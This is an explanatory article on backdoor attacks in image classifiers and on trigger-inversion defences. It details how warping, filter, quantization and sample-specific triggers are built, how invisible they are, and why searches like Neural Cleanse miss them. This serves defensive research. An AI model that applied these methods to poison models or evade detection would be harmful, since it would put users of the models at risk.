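# Inverting backdoor triggers that are not fixed patches: warping, filter, invisible and sample-specific triggers in image classifiers

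## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to invert one?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits or types of traffic sign. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a trained classifier that sends any picture with a particular change, the trigger, to a target class that an attacker chose in advance. Pictures without the trigger get their normal label. In trigger inversion, a defender who has never seen the trigger starts from the trained classifier and searches for a change to pictures that sets off the rule. Some authors call a backdoor a "Trojan" and inversion "reverse-engineering".

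Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. The last layer gives a probability for every class, and the label is the class with the highest one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a set of example images. No programmer writes the rules the network learns, and nobody can simply read them off the weights, so the network can contain a rule its owner does not know about.

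### How a backdoor gets into a model

Most later backdoor attacks descend from the one in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the network on the mixture. For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough to serve as the trigger. For each of the 90 pairs of source and target digits, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Gu et al. then trained a traffic-sign detector that mistook about 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs carried a yellow square. With 95% confidence, it also mistook a real stop sign, photographed with a Post-it note on it, for a speed-limit sign.

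Ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. A buyer who measures accuracy on held-out images is using images without the trigger, which the backdoored network classifies about as accurately as a clean network does.

An attacker can slip poisoned images into the victim's training data or supply a finished model that already contains the backdoor. Supplying the model gives the attacker more freedom, including control over the training procedure and the option of setting weights by hand. It also covers cases where the victim downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task, as people often do. The backdoor can partly survive this adaptation. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their American traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, the resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones.

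The choice of defence depends on the route. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that filtering the training data does nothing against a supplier who tampers with the model itself. Trigger inversion works for both routes because it inspects the finished model.

### What the defender has to work with

In the usual setting, someone has received a trained model from a third party and must decide whether to trust it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built its TrojAI programme around that situation.

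The defender has the whole model, including its weights, and a few clean, correctly labelled images. The defender can run images through the model and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if a given pixel or activation changed slightly. A search for the trigger can follow these gradients step by step. The defender has no poisoned images and no access to the training data, and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor.

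The number of clean images given to the defence varies between studies. Wang and colleagues used ten per class, which makes 100 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, gave every defence 5% of the training images, or 2,500 for the same dataset. Results from the two settings are therefore not quite comparable.

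### The search for a mask and a pattern

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard form of trigger inversion. In a clean model, it should take a large change to push every picture, whatever it shows, into the class "cat". If the model has a backdoor to "cat", a change no larger than the trigger is enough. A defender can therefore measure the smallest change that leads to each class and look for a class where that change is suspiciously small.

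To make this precise, let *x* be a clean image, *t* a pattern of coloured pixels of the same size, and *m* a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The altered image is

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, where it is 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two blend. The patch attacks of the time used only 0 and 1. The search allows fractions because gradient methods need quantities that they can change in small steps. One mask and one pattern serve for all images.

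For a candidate class *c*, with *f* as the network, the search then solves

minimise over m and t:  L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t ), c ) + λ |m|,  for x in the clean images

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the network confidently assigns the altered images to *c*. The second term penalizes the size of the mask. |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which for a sharp-edged patch is the number of pixels replaced. Without this penalty, pasting a complete picture of a cat over every image would be a valid but useless solution. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images were classified as *c* once altered.

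The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes with their median, which a few extreme values hardly change. Suppose ten classes give masks of 16, 80, 84, 88, 90, 92, 95, 97, 100 and 104 pixels. The median is 91. The median distance from it is 6.5, which becomes 9.6 after multiplying by a standard correction factor of 1.4826. The smallest mask is 75 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 75 / 9.6, or 7.8. The next smallest, at 80 pixels, has an index of 1.1. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2.

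The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models with patch or watermark triggers, and below 2 for the six matching clean models. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 classes that were not targets. Searching every class in that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, at 14.6 seconds per class, though a shortcut that dropped unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

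The test assumes that most classes are clean, since otherwise the median shifts. In a classifier for 43 types of traffic sign, detection became very difficult once more than eight classes each had their own trigger. The test also assumes that the trigger is small and the same in every image, an assumption that warps and colour filters break.

### One target class or many

Most of the backdoors described so far are all-to-one, meaning that the classifier assigns every triggered image to a single target class. In an all-to-all backdoor, the output depends on the image's true class. The usual rule changes class *y* to class *y* + 1, and the last class to the first. Gu and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for digits, so that a triggered 3 was classified as a 4, and it worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

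Under an all-to-all backdoor, the triggered images don't all go to one class, so a defender who searches for one change that sends every image to *c* is looking for a trigger the attacker didn't build. The natural remedy is to search separately for each pair of source and target class. That takes 90 searches instead of ten for ten classes, and 1,806 instead of 43 for 43 traffic signs.

Some attackers restrict the backdoor to a single source class, which has the same consequence. The TrojAI team made many such models. During training, they also put the trigger on images from other classes but kept the correct labels, so the network learned to ignore the trigger on those classes.

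### The feature extractor and the classification head

Much of the later work on inversion splits the network in two to analyse its internal activations. The feature extractor, *g*, turns an image *x* into a long vector of activations, and the classification head, *h*, turns that vector into class probabilities, so the whole network is f(x) = h(g(x)). The space of possible vectors at the split is called the feature space. Xu and colleagues split the network after the last convolutional layer, as is common. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the image; early ones respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into shapes.

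An early result hinted that backdoors are easier to see at this point. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Activations that respond to the trigger are backdoor features, and those that carry the image's true class are benign features. How cleanly the two separate in other attacks is an empirical question.

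### How researchers score an inversion, and how the scores can disagree

Six numbers recur in the experiments, but a defender in the field can obtain only two of them, because the other four require knowing the answer in advance.

| Measure | What it counts | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | Share of clean images that the model classifies correctly | The defender |
| Attack success rate of the inverted trigger | Share of images with the recovered trigger that go to the class under test | The defender |
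| Attack success rate of the planted trigger | Share of images with the attacker's own trigger that go to the target class | Someone who has the planted trigger |
| Detection accuracy | Share of models, clean and backdoored, that a method labels correctly | Someone who knows which models have a backdoor |
| Target identification rate | How often inversion on a backdoored model points to the true target class | Someone who knows the target class |
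| Feature distance | Distance in feature space between images with the inverted trigger and images with the planted one | Someone who has the planted trigger |

Detection accuracy is easy to confuse with target identification rate, especially because Xu and colleagues call the second one "detection success rate". To measure it, they trained ten backdoored models with different target classes and ran each inversion method five times on each model. They fed the resulting images to the model and took its most frequent output as the method's guess at the target class. With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%. The test includes no clean models, so a method that flagged every model as backdoored could still score 100%.

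Feature distance has no fixed scale. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, the Neural Cleanse search had a distance of 8.20 on a patch attack and identified the right target class in every run. On WaNet, an attack that warps the image, its distance was only 0.41, but it identified the right class in 16% of runs. Even within one attack, a smaller distance does not always mean the target is identified more reliably. A later method had a slightly larger distance on WaNet, 0.50, and identified the target in 86% of runs.

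The measures can disagree widely, as an invented example shows. An attacker plants a backdoor in a ten-class model so that faintly warping an image makes the model classify it as "ship". A defender runs the mask-and-pattern search and finds a small speckled patch that sends 95% of clean images to "ship". This inverted trigger has a high success rate and the correct target class, but it looks nothing like a warp, and the patched and warped images lie far apart in feature space. The defender then runs the same search on a model trained only on clean data and finds a similar patch that sends 94% of images to "ship". The patch exploits something that networks learn about ships in ordinary training. A defender who flags the first model because of the patch must also flag the second, so detection accuracy over the pair is 50%. Training the first model to ignore the patch may also leave the warp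 trigger still working.

Clean models with such weaknesses are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one widely used ImageNet classifier, where nobody had planted a backdoor, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the Neural Cleanse search can find a highly successful trigger for any class, whether or not the class has a backdoor. It links this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed patterns that make a clean network misclassify many images. These perturbations come from minimising the same loss.

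Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI. In nine of the first twelve rounds, which covered images and text, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors, though not all of those detectors used inversion.

An inverted trigger can still exploit the planted backdoor even if it looks little like the planted trigger. In one face recognition model that Wang and colleagues tested, the planted trigger was a square of about 3,500 pixels in the bottom right corner. The inverted trigger had a mask size of 311, appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different, but both triggers activated the same small group of neurons near the end of the network. The average activation of those neurons was 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the inverted trigger and 17.11 with the planted one.

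## How do warping, filter, quantization and sample-specific triggers change an image?

A patch trigger puts the same small block of pixels into every image. Other triggers spread a fainter change over the whole image, and most of them change each image differently. We can write any of these triggers as a function T that turns a clean image *x* into a triggered image T(x). For a patch, T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t, where m is the mask and t is the pattern. For the others, T can be a photo filter, a slight bending of the image, a rounding of its colours, or a neural network.

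An attacker can apply one rule T to every image x and still change different pixels by different amounts each time, because the pixel change T(x) − x can depend on x. Such a trigger is input-dependent. If a neural network produces the trigger separately for each image, it is also sample-specific.

### Blended and sinusoidal overlays

A blended trigger mixes a second picture into the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as the second picture, *k*, and computed

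T(x) = α k + (1 − α) x

where the blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. This is the mask-and-pattern formula with a mask value of α at every pixel, so one mask and one pattern describe the trigger completely, large as it is. The pixel change, α(k − x), still depends on what was there before. Suppose α is 0.2 and the overlay has the value 200 at some pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An original value of 100 becomes 120, while an original value of 250 becomes 240.

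As α grows, the attack succeeds more often and the overlay gets easier to see, although random noise stays unnoticed at higher ratios than the cartoon does. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest a small α for the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a larger one when the attacker uses the backdoor, so a deployed model can receive a stronger trigger than any in its training data.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added stripes to traffic signs instead:

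T(x) = x + v,  with v(i, j) = A sin(2π f j / w)

Here *i* is the row, *j* the column, *w* the width of the image, *f* the number of waves across it and *A* their strength. Because *v* depends only on the column, the stripes run vertically. The signs were 32 pixels wide, *f* was 6 and *A* was 20, so the stripes repeat about every five pixels and change no pixel value by more than 20. All three colour channels receive the same signal. The change is the same for every image, except where it would push a pixel past black or white. For handwritten digits, which sit on a dark and nearly uniform background, the trigger was a ramp that slowly brightens from left to right.

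People who know what to look for easily find the stripes that Barni and colleagues describe as almost invisible. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) mixed 25 traffic signs with triggered copies, explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort the images into clean and altered. The participants got 2.6% wrong for the sinusoidal trigger, 5.7% for a blended one and 7.4% for a patch, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

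### Filters and style transfer

A photo filter recalculates the colour of each pixel with a fixed formula. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. The first, a vintage-photography filter, replaces the red value *r* of each pixel with *p*√*r*, where *p* sets the strength, and leaves green and blue unchanged. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and *p* is 1, a red value of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and one of 0.81 becomes 0.9. The second, for greyscale digits, replaces each pixel value *x* with 255 − *x*, which swaps black and white.

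Filters like these give pixels of the same colour the same new colour, wherever they are in the picture. The pixel changes therefore differ between images only because the images' colours differ. Almost the whole picture changes, and a strong filter leaves an obvious colour cast.

DFST (deep feature space Trojan) replaces the colour formula with a neural network. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate between two collections of images. One network makes ordinary pictures look like sunset photographs, and the other reverses the effect. The pair is trained to restore the original image after translating it in both directions, which helps preserve the picture's content. The attacker keeps the first network and runs an image through it to trigger the backdoor. The network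 changes almost every pixel, and the change at each pixel depends on its surroundings as well as its colour.

A sunset look can pass for natural lighting, and Cheng and colleagues argue that it is less conspicuous than a filter or a patch. To support this, they gave the altered images to nine classifiers without a backdoor, which recognised 55% to 88% of the DFST sunset images and 16% to 68% of the images with an Instagram filter. On ImageNet, accuracy was slightly higher with the filter (68%) than with the sunset style (65%). Both changes can still greatly reduce accuracy, and one traffic-sign network fell from 96.3% on clean images to 58% with the sunset style and 16% with the filter. Because filters cause many errors in clean models too, a defender can't conclude from such errors alone that a model has a backdoor.

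The model can also learn something simpler than the full transformation. The sunset images had a purplish tint, and after ordinary poisoning a plain purple filter could set off the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to ignore such shortcuts, which makes the backdoor harder to invert.

### Smooth warping

WaNet bends the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it unevenly. Nguyen and Tran build the distortion in four steps:

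1. Lay a coarse grid of *k* by *k* control points over the image and give each point a random displacement, horizontal and vertical.
2. Divide the displacements by their average absolute size and multiply them by a strength *s*.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points, so that every pixel has its own displacement.
4. Trim any displacement that points outside the picture.

The result is a warp field, *M*. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its colour from a displaced position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the colour is a weighted average of the nearest ones. The default settings were k = 4 and s = 0.5.

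The attacker draws *M* once and uses it for every image, yet the pixel changes differ. Take a pixel whose displacement is half a pixel to the right, so that its new value is the average of its own and its right-hand neighbour's. In an even blue sky the two are equal and nothing changes. On an edge between black (0) and white (255), the pixel turns mid-grey. For small displacements, the change at position *p* is roughly

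T(x)(p) − x(p) ≈ M(p) · ∇x(p)

where ∇x is the slope of the brightness at that point. Flat areas stay as they are, and the change follows the outlines and textures of whatever the picture shows.

Nguyen and Tran found the distortion almost invisible with *k* below 6 and *s* below 0.75. Participants in their inspection test mislabelled 28.0% of the images and mistook 38.6% of the warped ones for clean. The warped signs they caught most often included a slightly misshapen round sign and one with a slightly curved edge. The attack still worked on 96% of 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone.

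The model was trained to respond to this particular warping field rather than to warping in general. With random noise added to the field, the CIFAR-10 model classified 93.55% of images correctly, close to its 94.15% on clean images. A defender who guesses that the trigger is a warp therefore still has to find a field close to the right one.

### Colour quantization with dithering

BppAttack takes its name from "bits per pixel". An ordinary image stores each colour value with 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, round every value to the nearest of a smaller set of levels:

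T(x) = 255 · round( (2^d − 1) · x / 255 ) / (2^d − 1)

The default of *d* = 5 bits leaves 32 levels, about 8.2 apart. A value of 102 rounds down to 98.7, while 103 rounds up to 106.9. Rounding alone shifts no value by more than about 4.

Rounding can leave visible bands where a colour changes gradually, as in a sky. To hide them, the attack uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds one pixel at a time and passes each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. If one pixel comes out too bright, its neighbours are more likely to come out too dark, so the average colour of the area stays about right. Dithering also makes the change at one pixel depend on the pixels around it, so the same colour can be rounded up in one place and down in another.

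The rule is the same for every image and uses no random pattern, secret image or trained network. It changes nearly the whole picture, but only faintly. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inspection test with 40 people and 25 traffic signs, participants mislabelled 49.4% of the images, which is no better than guessing, compared with 30.9% for WaNet. Using more bits makes the change smaller. The attack worked well up to 6 bits, but its success fell at 7, where the change was too slight for the network to learn reliably.

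A change that people cannot see may be easy for a program to find. A quantized image has at most 32 different values in each colour channel, and the paper that describes the attack suggests checking colour depth as a defence. But that check needs a triggered image, which a defender inspecting only the model does not have.

### Triggers that a network makes for each image

In the input-aware dynamic attack, neural networks design a new patch for every picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, keep the mask-and-pattern formula but make both parts depend on the image:

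T(x) = (1 − m(x)) ⊙ x + m(x) ⊙ t(x)

One network takes the clean image and returns the mask, and another returns the pattern. The mask limits how much of the image changes. The trigger's shape and colours can both differ from image to image. The attack does little to make the trigger invisible. The paper calls the patterns unnatural and lists realism as a goal for later work.

The ISSBA attack hides a message in the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, borrowed the method from steganography, the practice of concealing messages in ordinary-looking files. An encoder network takes a clean image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a near copy of the image with the string encoded as faint noise across the whole copy. They trained the encoder together with a decoder that recovers the string, while keeping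 the copy visually close to the original. The encoder fits the noise to each image, even when the string stays the same.

"Invisible" is a relative term. The usual measure of how closely an altered image matches the original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for closer matches. ISSBA scored 27.2 decibels on ImageNet, equivalent to a typical change of about 11 levels out of 255. The largest change in an image averaged 83 levels. Li and colleagues consider the images natural-looking, but Wang and colleagues, comparing the attack with their own BppAttack, noticed a "black fog" in one of them.

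The ratio is also a poor measure of how visible a change is to people. It averages over the whole image, so a faint 20-by-20-pixel patch in the corner of a 224-by-224 image scored a much better 45.8 decibels, even though Li and colleagues found the patch quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

### Does a trigger made for one image work on another?

Triggers can look different in every image and still be interchangeable. If they are, a defender needs to find only one of them. Nguyen and Tran therefore devised a cross-trigger test for the input-aware attack. They take an image *x* with the correct label *y*, pick a different image *x′* at random, generate the trigger for *x′*, and put it on *x*. The attack passes if the model still gives the correct label:

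f( (1 − m(x′)) ⊙ x + m(x′) ⊙ t(x′) ) = y

On CIFAR-10, the model assigned 99.32% of images with their own trigger to the target class, but it correctly classified 88.16% of images with another image's trigger. That accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points below the 94.65% it reached on clean images. Accuracy with another image's trigger was 95.25% on handwritten digits and 96.80% on traffic signs.

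This property depends on penalizing the model during training for responding to borrowed triggers. A CIFAR-10 model trained without that penalty did as well as the penalized one on clean images and on images with their own triggers, but its accuracy on images with borrowed triggers was only around 10%. A trigger made for one image could therefore work on any other, and Neural Cleanse easily detected this model, with an anomaly index of 9.43 against a threshold of 2.

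Of the properties described so far, this one works most directly against the mask-and-pattern search for a universal trigger, because the model has learned to ignore a pattern that does not match the image beneath it. Passing the test shows only that the attacker's own triggers are not universal. A universal patch may still exist, since even clean models have some.

ISSBA's triggers were much less sample-specific on faces than on ImageNet. Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another and counted how often the model chose the target class. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on a set of celebrity faces. The researchers suggest that the trigger generalizes across faces because they are so alike.

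A warping trigger applies the same warping field to every image, so a field taken from one image also works on another. The pixel change it produces differs between images because it follows the outlines of each picture. Adding one image's pixel change to another would leave faint traces of the first image's outlines without bending the second.

### What "feature-space", "dynamic" and "sample-specific" mean

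Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space attack as one in which the difference between the triggered image and the clean image is not a constant. "Feature space" usually refers to a network's internal activations, but the definition does not mention them. It is also broad enough to include a patch if "difference" means subtraction, because a white patch changes a black pixel by 255 and a white pixel by 0. Cheng and colleagues do count existing pixel-space attacks as instances. Of the triggers described here, only the sinusoidal one has a constant difference.

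Other papers classify triggers differently. Fu and colleagues call a trigger pixel-space if the operation that inserts it is fixed and independent of the image's content, so patches and blends are pixel-space triggers and filters are feature-space triggers. Their feature-space triggers also include natural ones, such as a green meadow behind a sheep, where the attacker may not need to edit the picture. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) sorts triggers into pixel, signal, feature and numerical spaces, with filters under signal, warping under feature and quantization under numerical.

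The term "dynamic" is also imprecise. Nguyen and Tran use it for a trigger computed from the image, but they also describe an earlier "dynamic" attack that picks from a set of patches and positions without regard to the image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang and colleagues use it for feature-space triggers in general, including warps.

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if no two images receive the same trigger. A fixed warp field would generally meet that condition too if "trigger" means the pixel change. If it means the rule that produces the change, even ISSBA doesn't meet the condition, because it uses one encoder for every image. The definition also doesn't require one image's trigger to fail on other images, as the result on faces shows.

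The table below lists each trigger's rule and the pixel change it produces. The percentages are the shares of images that participants mislabelled in Wang and colleagues' inspection test, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger | What stays the same for all images | How the pixel change varies | How much of the image changes | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Block of pixels and its position | With the pixels it covers | A small block | Easy to spot (5.0%) |
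| Blended | Overlay picture and blend ratio | With the original pixel value | Nearly all | Easy to spot at the strength tested (4.7%) |
| Sinusoidal | Striped signal | Not at all, apart from clipping | Nearly all | Easy to spot once explained (2.2%) |
| Filter | Colour formula | With the colour of each pixel | Nearly all | Often an obvious colour cast |
| DFST | Style-transfer network | With colour and surroundings | Almost all | Noticeable, but can pass for natural lighting |
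| WaNet | Warp field | With edges and textures | Mainly outlines and textured areas | Subtle (30.9%) |
| BppAttack | Rounding and dithering rule | With colour and neighbouring pixels | Nearly all, by a few levels | No better than guessing (49.4%) |
| Input-aware | Networks that make the mask and pattern | A new mask and pattern for each image | The part under the mask | Visible, unnatural patterns |
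| ISSBA | Encoder and hidden string | New noise for each image | Nearly all | Faint, with occasional artefacts |

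## Why does a search for one mask and one pattern miss these triggers?

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small mask can reach. Let δ(c) be the size of the smallest mask that sends every image to class *c*, and |T| the size of the mask of a trigger planted for the target class *t*. Wang and colleagues then expect that

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(c)  for every other class c

The left-hand inequality holds only if one mask and pattern can reproduce the trigger and work on every image, and the right-hand inequality holds only if the trigger is small. Warps violate the first condition because no mask and pattern can reproduce them, and input-aware triggers violate it because each one works on a single image. Some filters violate the second condition because they cover the whole image.

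### The formula cannot describe a warp

The formula computes each new pixel value from the old value at the same position, whereas a warp also uses values at neighbouring positions. For example, if a warp samples a row of pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 half a pixel to the right, each new value is the average of a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. The last pixel has no such neighbour and keeps its value.

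| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising row | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Rising row after the warp | 15 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Falling row | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Falling row after the warp | 35 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The warp adds 5 to the first three pixels of the rising row and subtracts 5 from the first three of the falling row, so adding a constant pattern cannot imitate it. Blending is more flexible because its effect depends on the old value, but it also fails. At pixel 3, the warp turns 30 into 35 in the rising row and 20 into 15 in the falling row, which doubles the difference between them from 10 to 20. The blending formula multiplies this difference by 1 − *m*, so *m* would have to be −1. Mask values lie between 0 and 1, so blending with a fixed pattern can never increase the difference between two images at any position.

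Allowing negative masks would not solve the problem, because the formula gives only one result for an old value of 30 at pixel 3. In the row 10, 20, 30, 20, that pixel again starts at 30, but the warp turns it into 25 instead of 35.

BppAttack's colour rounding also widens differences, since 102 and 103 become 98.7 and 106.9. The formula cannot reproduce many filters either. Increasing saturation moves each pixel's red, green and blue values away from its grey level, which depends on all three. Two pixels with the same red value can therefore end up with different red values, but the formula computes the new red from the old red alone. Fu and colleagues' vintage filter changes red everywhere and leaves green and blue untouched, which Neural Cleanse cannot do because it uses one mask for all three channels. Their filter for swapping black and white would need a mask value of 2, but the maximum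 is 1.

A search might still succeed by finding an approximation of the trigger, if the model responds to it. WaNet makes this harder by training its models to ignore warp fields similar to the trigger's.

### A filter can fit the formula and still be too large

Some filters do fit. One that fades a picture by replacing every value *x* with 0.8x + 30 is the same as a blend with a mask of 0.2 and a pattern of 150:

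(1 − 0.2) x + 0.2 · 150 = 0.8x + 30

The search penalizes the sum of the mask's values, which favors small patches over filters. In a 32-by-32 image, which has 1,024 positions, a filter's mask of 0.2 everywhere sums to about 205, while the mask of a 3-by-3 patch sums to 9. If the search finds a 90-pixel patch for a class without a backdoor, it can probably find one of about that size for the target class too, and that patch would have less than half the filter's penalty. Even if the search returned the filter, Neural Cleanse would not flag the class, because its outlier test flags only unusually small masks.

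Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, varied the weight of this penalty in a mask-and-pattern search on backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When they raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the inverted trigger's success rate fell from 83.73% to 43.32% for a patch attack. It fell much further for triggers that cover the whole image: from 90.21% to 10.02% for a blended overlay, from 76.38% to 0.05% for sinusoidal stripes and from 90.81% to 20.03% for WaNet. Trigger size doesn't fully explain these drops, because the rate also fell to 20.83% for BadCLIP, an attack with a specially optimized patch.

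Raising the size limit so that the search can find larger triggers produces false alarms. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ABS, a scanner that uses the behaviour of internal neurons to choose likely target classes and then optimizes a patch for them. The models came from the second round of the TrojAI competition, where the planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models, so a positive result at that limit provides very little evidence of a backdoor.

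### A trigger that works on one image only

An input-aware trigger fits the formula on any single image, but each image needs a different mask and pattern. The search averages the loss over all the defender's images, so a step towards one image's trigger lowers the loss on that image but does little to lower it on the others.

Searching for a separate mask and pattern for each image would turn up apparent triggers in almost any model, because even clean networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small, individually computed changes that cause a wrong label. Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by noting that the same trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial change made for one image does not work on others. If the search no longer requires one change to work across images, the defender needs another way to tell the two apart.

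### What the search returns instead

The optimizer returns a mask and a pattern whether or not they are close to the planted trigger. The pattern often resembles part of an object in the target class. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 25-by-25-pixel patch with features like a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. In a clean TrojAI model, two classes of artificial traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS produced a patch that resembled the target class's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a backdoor.

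The other common result is a noise-like universal adversarial perturbation, which *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) names as a known source of false positives in searches for small triggers. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) shows how different such a result can look from a recovered patch. It studies encoders, which are networks that turn images into feature vectors without assigning classes. When the planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, the inverted triggers used few pixels and tended to cluster towards that corner, while those from clean encoders used far more pixels, scattered over almost the whole image. Neural Cleanse relies on a contrast of this kind, but a warping trigger has no small patch for the search to find.

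A broader trigger formula would not remove the ambiguity between planted and natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues looked in normally trained models for counterparts to 20 types of planted backdoor from the literature, and found them for most types. Existing scanners could detect at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors the team identified, so a search that covers more kinds of trigger will also find more weaknesses that nobody planted.

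### How the older searches scored

Two papers by largely the same team report how these searches perform on more complex triggers. Each paper compares the older searches with a new method that the team developed.

For the UNICORN experiments, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ten clean images per class. Besides Neural Cleanse, they ran K-arm, which concentrates computing time on the most promising classes; TABOR, which penalises implausible trigger shapes; and a topological method, which favours triggers that form a single connected piece. All four look for one mask and one pattern. The table gives the inverted trigger's success rate on images not used in the search. The planted triggers all succeeded on more than 95% of images.

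| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | TABOR | Topological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 94.57% | 92.48% |
| Blended | 90.75% | 88.24% | 90.32% | 91.74% |
| Sinusoidal | 89.69% | 91.32% | 86.93% | 89.33% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 65.28% | 68.69% | 69.94% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 63.54% | 65.02% | 67.24% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 72.93% | 68.01% | 70.87% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 62.50% | 64.86% | 62.06% |
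| BppAttack | 55.83% | 59.84% | 49.01% | 60.18% |

The searches did about as well on the blended and sinusoidal triggers, which cover the whole image, as on the patch, so size alone evidently isn't what makes a search fail. Both triggers put the same picture or stripes in the same place every time, so a small, strong piece of one may be enough to activate the backdoor. Warping and quantization add no fixed pattern from which a search could copy such a piece.

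The mask-and-pattern formula seems to be part of the reason the search misses filter triggers. Wang and colleagues added a constraint to Neural Cleanse that steers it towards backdoor features inside the network. On the 1977 filter, this raised the inverted trigger's success rate only from 63.63% to 70.35%, and detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55.0%.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* measures detection accuracy instead. For each attack on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet-18 models. They tested ABS, K-arm, TABOR and DeepInspect, which uses a generative network to produce the trigger.

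| Method | Filter | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepInspect | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| TABOR | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| K-arm | 50% | 73% | 55% |

A method that calls every model clean would score 50% here. K-arm did this with the filter models, although it had classified every model correctly in the patch test. ABS found 13 of the 20 filter backdoors, 11 of the WaNet ones and only 3 of the input-aware ones, without flagging any clean model. It may have done better on filters because its designers had them in mind; the paper that introduced ABS also introduced this filter attack.

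### Is a 60% success rate a partial recovery?

On a ten-class model backdoored with WaNet, Neural Cleanse returned a trigger that worked on 61.90% of images. We can't tell how much of the backdoor this trigger captures without knowing how well the same search does when it targets the same class in a clean model, and Wang and colleagues do not report success rates for clean models.

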